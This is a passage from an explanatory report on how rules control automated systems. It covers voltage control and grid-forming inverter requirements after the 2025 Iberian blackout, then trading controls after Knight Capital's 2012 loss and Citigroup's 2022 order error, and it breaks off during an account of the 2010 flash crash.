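| Equipment | Compliance | Weakness in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and solar plants with a fixed ratio | Used the mode that Spanish rules had set for them | The mode did not respond to voltage |
| Conventional power stations | Some missed the target of matching their reference 75 per cent of the time, unless they had an exemption | No required speed of response and no financial penalty |
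| Plants' protection settings | Many diverged from the requirements | Others were not aligned with what the grid needed |
| Shunt reactors | The panel reported no breach | Manual switching was too slow |

Part of the problem was that Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, which left plants little margin before their protection tripped. Portugal's limit was 420 kV. The American curve would have required solar plants to stay connected for half an hour at 435 kV, or 1.09 times the normal voltage, but for only one second at 445 kV. Better protection settings would have delayed the disconnections, but equipment on the grid would still have had to absorb the reactive power.

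The panel's report leaves liability to national authorities. Red Eléctrica, the operator of Spain's transmission grid, blamed power stations that had failed to control the voltage, while the power companies blamed Red Eléctrica for scheduling too few power stations that day. The panel's findings partly support both, since some power stations missed their target and the operator relied on slow manual switching. The political argument was about whether Spain's reliance on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants had exposed the grid to a blackout. The government and some experts denied that they had, according to The Citizen's *'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026). The panel's report supports the narrower criticism that the rules did not require wind and solar plants to help control the voltage, although they could have done so.

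The panel recommended using existing technology to change voltage control, protection settings and monitoring. Several of its proposals concern how generators respond to voltage, which the rules for grid-forming inverters also address.

### Data centres

Large consumers can disconnect together too. Data centres protect their servers with batteries and generators, and switch to them when the supply voltage dips. In July 2024, repeated faults on a line in northern Virginia caused data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand at once. Some of their systems counted the dips and stayed on backup until staff reconnected them by hand. This left the grid with too much power, the reverse of the problem at Odessa, and the voltage rose.

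A ride-through rule for data centres would therefore have to cover how they reconnect as well as whether they stay connected. If 1,500 MW of demand returned in the same second, the grid would suddenly be short by that amount. The data centre, like the solar plant, has little reason to accept the risk of staying connected, since its owner pays for damaged servers while everyone on the grid shares the cost of a disturbance.

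Texas has moved ahead of the national regulator. Its main grid operator, ERCOT, has ride-through requirements for data centers and other computational loads and requires detailed computer models to check that they can comply, according to a law firm's briefing, Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). NERC has issued alerts about large loads, and by July 2026 FERC had ordered mandatory standards. NERC must still draft the standards, and FERC must approve them. For inverters, that process took three years from FERC's order to the first compliance date.

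## Performance requirements for grid-forming inverters

A generator in a conventional power station produces its own voltage. When a line trips or a large load switches on, the generator's current changes at once, without a controller having to measure anything, because its heavy rotor cannot change position instantly. Most solar plants, wind farms and batteries do not respond this way, because their inverters take their timing from a voltage that other machines supply. As conventional power stations close, fewer machines remain to hold that voltage steady.

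A grid-following inverter tracks the grid's voltage wave with a phase-locked loop and feeds in current synchronized to it. This is the control that miscalculated the frequency during the Blue Cut fire. The inverter is designed to keep its current unchanged for about five cycles after a disturbance, or a tenth of a second at 50 Hz. On a grid supplied only by such inverters, each would follow a voltage wave shaped by the others' currents, and no source would keep the voltage and frequency steady.

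A grid-forming inverter keeps its internal voltage nearly constant during those first cycles and lets the circuit determine the current. It then gradually adjusts its voltage and frequency to stay in step with other sources. NERC's *Grid Forming Functional Specifications for BPS-Connected Battery Energy Storage Systems* (2023) concludes that a grid dominated by inverters needs some grid-forming inverters unless operators add rotating equipment. One study it cites put the necessary share at 30 per cent or more, though this varies by grid.

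The share was then close to zero on nearly every large grid. NERC recommended grid-forming control for all new batteries on the high-voltage network because they need little extra hardware for it. About 680 GW of batteries were waiting for connection in the United States at the end of 2022. NERC warned that, without a requirement or an incentive, developers were planning them as grid-following.

### Why the rules describe behaviour

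NERC considered the lack of clear connection requirements one of the biggest obstacles to grid-forming inverters. Such requirements are hard to write because these inverters can be built in many ways. Some simulate a spinning generator in software, while others adjust their frequency in proportion to the power they deliver.

Manufacturers keep their control algorithms secret and can change them after installation through wireless updates. The UNIFI Consortium, an American group of laboratories, universities, utilities and manufacturers, wrote in its *UNIFI Specifications for Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Resources* (2024) that each manufacturer may define "grid-forming" slightly differently. The consortium feared that inverters would respond differently to the same event, as earlier inverters had.

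The rules therefore set performance requirements, but their writers have sometimes had to remove a design restriction. Great Britain's grid code originally restricted virtual impedance, in which software makes an inverter behave as if there were a larger coil between it and the grid. The regulator approved removing this restriction in July 2024, according to the *Grid Forming Guidance Note* from NESO, the British system operator.

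ENTSO-E's *Grid forming capability of power park modules* (2025) proposes detailed requirements to accompany NC RfG 2.0, the planned revision of the EU's 2016 code for new generators. The report neither requires nor forbids virtual impedance.

### A voltage source behind an impedance

The draft European code would require a plant to behave like an ideal voltage source connected to the grid through a fixed impedance. Most of that impedance is reactance, the opposition of coils and power lines to a changing current.

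One test of this behaviour is a phase shift, in which the grid's voltage wave suddenly jumps forwards or backwards in time. A shift of 10 degrees on a 50 Hz grid is a jump of 0.56 milliseconds. Losing a power station or switching a line can cause one. ENTSO-E estimates the immediate change in a plant's active current, the part that delivers real power, as follows:

change in current ≈ [sin(δ + γ) − sin δ] / x

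Here δ is the angle by which the inverter's internal voltage leads the grid before the event, γ is the further angle by which the grid falls back, and x is the total reactance between the internal voltage and the point where the shift occurs. Engineers express current and reactance "per unit", as fractions of the plant's rated values.

Suppose an idle battery (δ = 0) has a total reactance of 0.3 per unit to that point, and the grid's voltage angle falls back by 10 degrees. If the voltage is near normal, the battery's output rises by sin 10° / 0.3, or about 0.58 per unit, so a 100 MW battery supplies about 58 MW at once. A grid-following inverter would not respond to the shift itself.

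If the same battery starts at full output, its internal voltage already leads the grid by about 17.5 degrees. The formula then gives an additional current of 0.54 times the rated value, which brings the total to 1.54 times, more than many inverters can carry.

Reactance is the main thing the designer controls here, so ENTSO-E proposes limiting it at the connection point to 0.35 per unit on medium-voltage networks and 0.5 on high-voltage ones. A battery with a total reactance of 0.5 would supply only 0.35 in the example. Very low reactance is also undesirable because it makes the plant react strongly to small disturbances, particularly on a strong grid, which needs less support.

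The proposed test allows for imperfect measurements and for the response fading as the inverter realigns. The change in current must reach at least half the calculated value (0.29 in the example) within 10 milliseconds. Two batteries with the same declared reactance could therefore both pass even if one gave nearly twice the support of the other.

### Changing frequency and damping

Inverters can also imitate the inertia of a spinning generator, which gives up stored energy as the frequency falls. The European texts call this synthetic inertia:

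extra power = T × (rate of change of frequency / 50 Hz) × rated power

T is the mechanical starting time, named after the time a turbine and generator of the same rating would need to reach full speed from rest. In ENTSO-E's example, T is 25 seconds and the frequency falls by 2 Hz a second, so a 1 MW plant has to supply an extra 25 × (2 / 50) × 1 = 1 MW. If the frequency fell by 0.5 Hz a second, the plant would supply an extra 0.25 MW.

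A 100 MW plant with this setting supplies only about 35 kWh over the largest frequency fall in the draft code, from 50 to 47.5 Hz. Supplying enough power is harder, because a plant already at full output needs twice its rated capacity to meet the 2 Hz case.

ENTSO-E therefore does not require plants to hold back output for this purpose, and plants with little or no stored energy need only reduce their power. The national operator chooses T and may ask larger plants for additional stored energy. SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, objected that the report required additional power as well as the "additional energy" in the draft code, which could mean large reserves and high costs.

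An inverter that imitates a rotor can also swing like one. After a disturbance, power can oscillate as it does between real generators, so the rules require damping. ENTSO-E recommends a damping ratio of at least 5 per cent for swings between 0.1 and 10 Hz, and expects much more from batteries. At 5 per cent, each peak is about 73 per cent as high as the one before. The British rules specify an equivalent damping factor between 0.2 and 5.0. If that factor is read as a damping ratio, each peak at the lower limit is about 28 per cent as high as the one before.

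WindEurope, the wind industry's association, argued that a damping ratio suits wind turbines badly because their drive trains add vibrations. It proposed that swings should halve within 5 seconds. This is looser than ENTSO-E's 5 per cent ratio for swings at 1 Hz, which would have to halve in about 2.2 seconds, but much stricter at 0.1 Hz, where the ratio would allow 22 seconds.

### At the current limit

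An overloaded generator can briefly carry several times its rated current, but an inverter has to limit its current to protect its electronics. Most of the disagreement is about what an inverter should do when it reaches that limit, because it can no longer behave like an ideal voltage source.

When the ideal current exceeds an inverter's limit, ENTSO-E requires the inverter to reduce active and reactive current in the same proportion. If the ideal current were 1.2 active and 0.9 reactive, the total would be 1.5, by Pythagoras. An inverter limited to 1.0 would cut both by a third, to 0.8 and 0.6. Under the default in the American ride-through standard, which gives reactive current priority, it would supply 0.9 reactive and only 0.44 active. ENTSO-E rules out such priorities for grid-forming units. It also requires the inverter to stay connected and to return to normal behaviour as soon as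 the ideal current is back within the limit.

WindEurope complained that this prescribes a control method, because it saw no feasible way to meet the rule except by varying the effective reactance. ENTSO-E maintains that the rule specifies only what an observer can measure from the grid side. If WindEurope is right about the alternatives, it has the stronger argument, because a performance requirement that only one design can meet effectively prescribes that design.

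Great Britain leaves more to the owner, who declares the plant's peak current and the largest phase shift to which it will respond in full. The recommended value is only 5 degrees, although the plant must stay connected through a shift of 60 degrees. In the worked example, a battery that declared 5 degrees would add about 0.29, compared with 0.58 for the ideal circuit.

### What the texts specify and leave open

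| Text | What it specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| British grid code, change GC0137 | Voltage source behind an impedance, damping range, fault current within 5 milliseconds | Peak current, phase-shift limit and inertia, which the owner declares |
| UNIFI specifications, version 2 | Functions expected of grid-forming inverters of any size or technology | Relaxed criteria where equipment or local conditions limit a plant, by agreement between the parties |
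| NERC's 2023 paper | A functional definition and three tests for batteries | How many grid-forming plants each region needs, and the local connection terms |
| ENTSO-E's 2025 report | Reactance caps, response times, behaviour at the current limit, test methods | The amount of inertia, and whether to follow the report at all |
| Draft NC RfG 2.0 | Voltage source behind an impedance, synthetic inertia | Detailed values, and whether some sizes of plant have to comply |

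UNIFI distinguishes grid-forming from grid-following inverters less strictly than the other texts do, noting that newer grid-following plants can also respond within a few cycles. It sorts inverters into four categories by the services they provide, and plants in the highest category can also restart a dead grid.

The texts can also conflict with older rules. The UNIFI Consortium warns that standards written for grid-following inverters may inadvertently limit grid-forming ones, which may be slower to return to a set power level because they prioritise voltage. SolarPower Europe gave the example of a laboratory test by Terna, the Italian grid operator, that limits overshoot to 5 per cent of rated power when a battery makes a full-scale change in output. But a plant that imitates inertia correctly will tend to overshoot.

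### How testers check a plant

Operators rely heavily on simulation. NESO requires a validated computer model before it lets a plant connect provisionally, and uses simulations for events that would disturb other users if staged on the real network. If later monitoring shows that the plant and its model behave differently, the owner has at most 54 days to supply a corrected model.

ENTSO-E proposes a laboratory test that imitates the loss of the last rotating generator. The inverter and a resistor run side by side on a grid connection until a switch disconnects both, so that the inverter alone supplies the resistor. The inverter's voltage must come close to a clean sine wave, within 5 per cent of normal voltage, in under 5 milliseconds and settle there within 15. Dividing the change in voltage by the change in current gives the effective impedance. The inverter may shut down after about three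 more cycles, because the test does not cover running a small grid for long.

The same arrangement can measure inertia. In ENTSO-E's example, an imbalance of 20 per cent of rated power changes the frequency by 0.5 Hz a second, so T is 0.2 / (0.5 / 50), or 20 seconds.

Field tests are harder because nobody can change a national grid's frequency to test one plant. NESO instead accepts a type test, in which one unit of a product is tested on an isolated network and the result counts for the others. Plants must also record frequency and phase shifts at least every 10 milliseconds, so that real disturbances provide evidence unavailable from staged tests.

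### The limits of testing one plant at a time

All these methods test a plant against a simplified grid, such as a voltage source behind an impedance, a programmable power supply or a resistor. None of ENTSO-E's proposed tests connects the unit to another manufacturer's grid-forming inverter. The IETF's RFC 9743 also has to cover designs not yet invented, but reviewers can at least test a new congestion control algorithm against Reno and CUBIC, while the grid rules have no equivalent set of reference designs.

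Zanabria, Mberou and colleagues (2025), engineers at the French grid operator RTE, wrote that there was still no consensus on how to verify grid-forming behaviour when a plant connects. A plant's response depends on the type of disturbance, the tuning of its controls and the impedance of the network. A plant that passes a test on one simplified grid may therefore respond differently at another connection point, even with no other inverters nearby.

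ENTSO-E addresses part of the problem with a test in which the unit's own response moves the frequency. Traditional tests varied the frequency of a supply too strong for the unit to affect, and so missed several kinds of instability. WindEurope called the new test unnecessary because the draft code does not require plants to run in isolation. The objection is mistaken because the test isolates the unit to expose these instabilities.

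ENTSO-E also proposes a form of passivity, the rule that each device meets individually to protect the whole group. An inverter's effective impedance should have a positive real part from 100 Hz up to a limit between 1,000 and 2,500 Hz, so that the inverter absorbs energy from oscillations in that range. Testers check this by adding a small voltage of 0.5 to 3 per cent at one frequency after another and measuring the resulting current.

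This proposal is the best suited to a grid full of unknown designs, but it does not cover swings below 100 Hz, where much of the grid-forming control acts. The technical group also weakened its wording from "shall" to "should" during drafting, and WindEurope asked readers to treat it as a recommendation.

### Trials and makers' objections

The evidence is strongest for batteries. NERC considered grid-forming batteries commercially available and proven in the field, though it still wanted careful testing on North American grids before wide deployment. SolarPower Europe, an industry association, cites more than 3 GW of battery projects with response times under 5 milliseconds. The main uncertainty is how batteries from several makers behave together when they supply most of a region's power, which these figures do not show.

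Grid-forming technology is less advanced in wind and solar than in storage. WindEurope said that full grid-forming capability from wind turbines was still several years away and would need much more than small changes to the controls. ENTSO-E described the technology as immature outside storage. It acknowledged that testers had tried its methods on several units but not on the full range of sizes, types and laboratory equipment.

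Experience in Britain has exposed a flaw in the grid code's original definition of peak current. The definition includes the current that a plant supplies for inertia and damping, but that current builds up during an event rather than arriving at its start. As an interim measure, NESO now assesses peak current from the phase-shift response alone. An expert group was preparing a formal correction, which NESO expected to enter the code-change process in late 2025.

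Both industry associations want operators to buy inertia through markets, as Great Britain does, rather than require it from every plant. After the 2016 code, countries wrote many different national rules, and CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, feared that manufacturers would again have to develop and certify a separate control for each one. A market could pay for the costlier equipment, but manufacturers would still need separate controls unless the national markets used the same specification.

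### What is in force

Great Britain has had rules for grid-forming plants since the regulator approved GC0137 in February 2022, but they apply only to owners who choose to offer the service. Australia has a voluntary specification and published a test framework in January 2024. The UNIFI and NERC documents are guidance.

The EU's revised code is not yet in force. The EU agency for energy regulators proposed it in December 2023, but a Commission official told the Grid Connection European Stakeholder Committee (2025) that a heavy workload and a lack of resources would delay it. The Commission published its own draft in July 2026 and took comments until 25 August.

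Giner Folqués (2026), in *ENTSO-E's Ongoing Guidance Document on National Implementation of NC RfG 2.0*, expected the code to enter into force at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. ENTSO-E would then have six months to publish guidance, which national operators need not follow. The code would require grid-forming capability for some sizes of plant and let each country decide for others. The DSO Entity (2025), which represents Europe's local network operators, expected that larger plants would have to run in grid-forming mode within three years of the code's completion.

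Some countries have already begun writing their own requirements. Germany published recommended requirements for an inertia market in 2024, and Red Eléctrica (2025) drew up a Spanish specification that refers to both the draft code and ENTSO-E's report.

How far the requirements should apply to existing plants is unsettled. BDEW's *Review of the Network Code on requirements for grid connection of generators* (2026), from the German energy industry, asks the Commission to limit authorities' power to apply the new rules to existing plants, and to exempt those connected before the 2016 code. NERC thought that converting existing batteries to grid-forming control might need only new software, but that each conversion would require a new study of its effect on the grid. It therefore advised building the capability into new batteries from the start.

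## Knight Capital and the controls required of trading firms

In a stock market, many of the controllers are trading programs. They measure prices and the state of their own orders, then send new orders, which move the prices that other programs measure. On 1 August 2012 a program at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, traded 397 million shares in about 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The main account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

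### The eighth server

Knight's router, SMARS, received customers' orders from other parts of the firm's system, split them into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail customers that was due to start on 1 August. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg.

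Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. The function originally counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to an earlier point in the router's program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if it was switched on again.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its eight servers in stages, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. When trading began, seven servers handled the customers' orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag switched on Power Peg, which traded an average of 1.9 million shares for each customer order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were filled but did not pass this on to the router.

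Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that worked. The flag then switched on Power Peg there as well.

By the end Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it had sold shares it did not own. This also affected other traders, as the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

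### Which control would have stopped it, and when

| Time | What happened | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved the share count | Retesting of old code after a change |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed a server | A second person to check the installation |
| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | The first of 97 automatic e-mails reported the error "Power Peg disabled" | Alerts that somebody had to read |
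| 9:30 a.m. | The market opened and the extra orders began | A comparison of orders leaving the router with orders entering it |
| Probably seconds later | The unwanted position passed $2 million | An automatic block tied to the position limit |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff searched for the fault | A procedure for disconnecting the router |

Orders meant for trading before the official opening triggered the e-mails, which could have given Knight 89 minutes' warning. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and the staff who received them generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

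Once the market was open, only an automatic control could have kept the loss small. Knight collected the surplus shares in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. The positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, to a final total of $6.65 billion. At that pace, an automatic block at the account's limit would have stopped the router within the first second, and even a firm-wide cap of $100 million would have stopped it after about 40 seconds. Senior staff noticed the position growing at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

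Disconnecting the router by hand would have been slower, but if staff had done it at 9:40, they would still have avoided more than three-quarters of the position, again assuming that it grew evenly.

A check by a second technician would have been the cheapest safeguard, but only against this particular mistake. Comparing the orders entering and leaving the router would have caught any fault that made it trade too much, including faults nobody had thought of. The SEC criticised Knight for preferring to fix specific problems rather than guard against a wider range of faults. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could also send erroneous orders.

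### The Market Access Rule

A rule against this kind of failure was already in force. In November 2010 the SEC (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, which most brokers had to follow from July 2011. Investors generally reach an exchange through a broker. Some brokers had let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier without any checks, a practice called naked access. The broker was legally responsible for these trades but might not know about them. The SEC gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault takes two minutes to detect, the program will have sent $720 million of orders.

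The rule bans naked access by requiring a broker to check every order before it reaches the market. Its main requirements are:

- **Credit and capital thresholds.** The broker must block orders that would exceed a preset total for a customer or for the broker itself.
- **Erroneous and duplicate orders.** It must block orders whose price or size is out of bounds, judged singly or over a short period, and orders that look like repeats.
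- **Direct and exclusive control.** The broker must run these checks itself and may not rely on a customer's assurances. It can hand some of them to a customer that is also a registered broker and is better placed to carry them out.
- **Annual review and certification.** The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

The rule contains no numbers. Controls must be "reasonably designed" and thresholds "appropriate", and the broker decides what that means for its own business.

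Knight had gone through the required steps. Its compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked and concluded that the firm complied, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, a drafting error that he did not notice. The certificate was weak evidence of safety because the review behind it had checked only whether Knight's existing controls worked.

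Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule and had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the trading loss, so the loss was probably the stronger warning to other brokers.

### Testing, limits and the kill switch in Europe

European law has much more detailed rules on how a firm should manage its algorithms. The EU's directive on financial markets, MiFID II, sets the general duty, and a technical standard called RTS 6 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) sets out the details. Britain kept the standard after leaving the EU.

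RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm before using it, in an environment separate from live trading, to establish that it behaves as intended and keeps working in a stressed market. The firm must also run a conformance test with the exchange's system, covering how the exchange matches orders and how the algorithm processes the exchange's data. A person chosen by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must record who made each material change and who approved it.

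The firm must then deploy the algorithm gradually, setting limits on the number of securities it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of exchanges it uses.

During trading, four pre-trade controls apply to every order:

1. Price collars block orders too far from a set price range.
2. A maximum value applies to each order.
3. A maximum number of shares or contracts applies to each order.
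4. Message limits cap the number of orders, changes and cancellations.

A separate control counts a strategy's executions and, after a preset number, disables the system until a designated staff member turns it back on. The trader and an independent risk function must monitor the trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds.

The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. For this, the firm needs to be able to trace each order to the algorithm, trader or client responsible. Once a year the firm assesses its own compliance, writes a validation report and tests its systems with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

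The testing that RTS 6 requires in a separate environment would probably not have caught Knight's fault, since the new code was correct but one server never received it. The limit on repeated executions would have stopped Power Peg early. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have undone the trades already made, and the router would have replaced the cancelled orders with new ones. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down the algorithm itself without disrupting the market.

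### Regulation AT and the principles that replaced it

In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed a rulebook closer to the European one. Regulation AT, for "automated trading", would have required pre-trade controls and testing by trading firms, with further controls at their brokers and at the exchanges. Some firms that traded only with their own money would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time. The proposal would also have required firms to keep their source code available for inspection, which traders strongly opposed because the code contains their strategies. The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in 2020.

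The CFTC instead adopted three short principles for exchanges. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions caused by electronic trading. It must also put every electronic order through its own pre-trade controls and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

Putting the duty on exchanges has the advantage of covering every order, including those from firms that the CFTC does not register. But an exchange has much less information than the firm. To the exchanges, each of Knight's orders was a valid order from a large broker, and only Knight's own records could show that the customers already had their shares. An exchange can detect an unusual price or number of messages and pause trading, but it cannot check whether an order matches what the sender meant to do.

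### Limits set too high to work

Neither the American rule nor RTS 6 gives a figure for any limit, so a firm can have every required control and still set the limits so loosely that they never take effect. In 2016 the SEC fined Merrill Lynch $12.5 million over erroneous orders that had disrupted the market on at least 15 occasions. The firm's limit for one stock was 5 million shares per order, roughly 63 times the 79,000 or so shares that traded each day.

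Citigroup's London trading arm made a much larger mistake on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. A trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units. This created a basket worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

The trader did check one figure on the screen, which multiplied the units by the price of the index. The feed that supplied the price was down, so the software used −1 instead of $7,684.40. The figure therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields gave the correct total.

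A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were overridable soft blocks. One soft block had a $100 million limit for the whole basket, but it could not show the basket's value without market data. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click, then accepted a final confirmation showing a remaining total of about $196 billion.

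| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading algorithm's system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| The system suspended them during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still open when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold on European exchanges | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The algorithm was spreading its sales over the day, which limited the damage. Even so, a broad index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

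The hard block that mattered most was a limit of $2 billion for each stock. An average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. Across 349 stocks, this limit would have allowed a basket of up to $698 billion. Limits on individual stocks have the same weakness as the cap on each controller's gain, because the total still grows with the number of stocks or controllers. Citigroup later cut the limit to $250 million, which would still allow $87 billion across the same number of stocks. It also added a hard block of $4 billion for a whole basket, which the FCA considered the primary control against such errors. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013.

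Another Citigroup control suspended an order if the stock's price moved by more than a set percentage. Citigroup raised that limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020 because markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years.

The people monitoring the trades also failed to catch the error in time. The responsible team was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts within six seconds and passed none on. It called other desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had found the error on a risk screen and cancelled the order.

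The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, adds that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, when following a trade through all of them could have exposed the gaps. An incident in May 2018 had already shown how a control in one system can cause trouble in the next. Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two and sent the first part in time, but did not see the rejected sale until the auction had closed. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

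Citigroup paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the PRA in 2024, after discounts for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised it. Unlike in Knight's case, the fines together exceeded the trading loss. The PRA treated the failures as especially serious because it had repeatedly warned Citigroup about its trading controls since 2018.

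### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms simulated only a narrow range of market conditions, and some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's simulations. Some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6.

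The review began with the firms' own self-assessments, followed by data requests and meetings, so its verdict on pre-trade controls is weaker evidence of how they would perform on a day like 2 May 2022. The sample also included no banks like Citigroup. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA asked two of the firms to formally attest that they were making the required improvements.

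The 2022 crash in the Nordic markets, which were among those hit by Citigroup's order, prompted the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, and national regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had such controls but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, ESMA treats hard blocks as mandatory and soft blocks as recommended, and expects firms to document how they chose their limits. This addresses the weakness in the Merrill Lynch and Citigroup cases, though the briefing is not binding and firms still choose the limits.

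MiFID II and RTS 6 do not mention artificial intelligence. The law firm Macfarlanes reports that ESMA still expects trading firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the annual self-assessment. Linklaters, another law firm, reports that ESMA expects them to be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The FCA did not include a section on AI in its review and asked only that testing keep pace with technology.

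The European approach requires a new test after every material change to an algorithm, which is hard to apply to machine learning. ESMA suggests retesting whenever a firm retrains or modifies a machine-learning component, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change. A firm whose model adjusts itself every day would have to decide how much drift counts as a material change.

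Pre-trade limits avoid that problem because they apply to an order whether it came from a typing error, a forgotten function or a learned strategy. A cap on the value of a basket does not prevent losses or manipulation within the cap, so supervisors still depend on testing and surveillance for those.

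## The 2010 flash crash and the limits set by exchanges

Position limits and kill switches inside a trading firm cover only that firm's orders. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC published the official account in September 2010, and it does not attribute the crash to a malfunctioning program like Knight's. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post, reprints most of the account's summary.

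### A sale tied to trading volume

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Worries about Greek debt had already made buyers scarce. Berman (2010), an SEC official who worked on the investigation, said in the speech *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that standing offers to buy had shrunk from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon.

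At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a fall in price. The staffs withheld its name, but the Los Angeles Times (2010) reported that officials had confirmed it was Waddell & Reed. The company had taken more than five hours to make an earlier sale of that size, using both human traders and programs that considered price and time. This time it used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale finished in about 20 minutes.

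Tying sales to volume normally keeps a large order unobtrusive, because the program sells more only when the market is busier. The method fails if volume rises because traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. Suppose that every contract the program sells leads to 5 contracts of trading in the next minute. After selling 1,000 contracts, it sells 9 per cent of 5,000, or 450, and its sales shrink each minute. If every contract leads to 20 contracts of trading, it sells 1,800 in the next minute and 3,240 in the one after. Its sales grow whenever each contract sold leads to more than 1/0.09, or about 11, contracts of trading. The example leaves out all other trading, but it shows how a modest share of volume can act as a gain that is too high.

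High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and rarely hold much for long, bought many of the first contracts and built up a holding of about 3,300. They then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44 p.m. In those four minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the sell program responded to the extra volume by selling faster. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy had dropped to about 1,000 contracts by then, and the price fell by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds.

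At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It guards against chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. In a thin market, each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange paused trading if stop orders would have moved the E-mini's price more than six index points in either direction. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new opening price. The price steadied as soon as trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. it was nearly back to its earlier level.

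Shares had a second crisis while the E-mini was recovering. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares, had systems that stopped trading after unusual price moves. Staff then had to decide whether the prices were real and whether to continue, and a significant number of firms withdrew. Procter & Gamble's share price was down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later. Berman estimated that $25 million of buying at the first price would have absorbed the sales. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 level, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled those trades that evening.

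### Programs that worked as intended

Each type of program had a rule that made sense for its owner.

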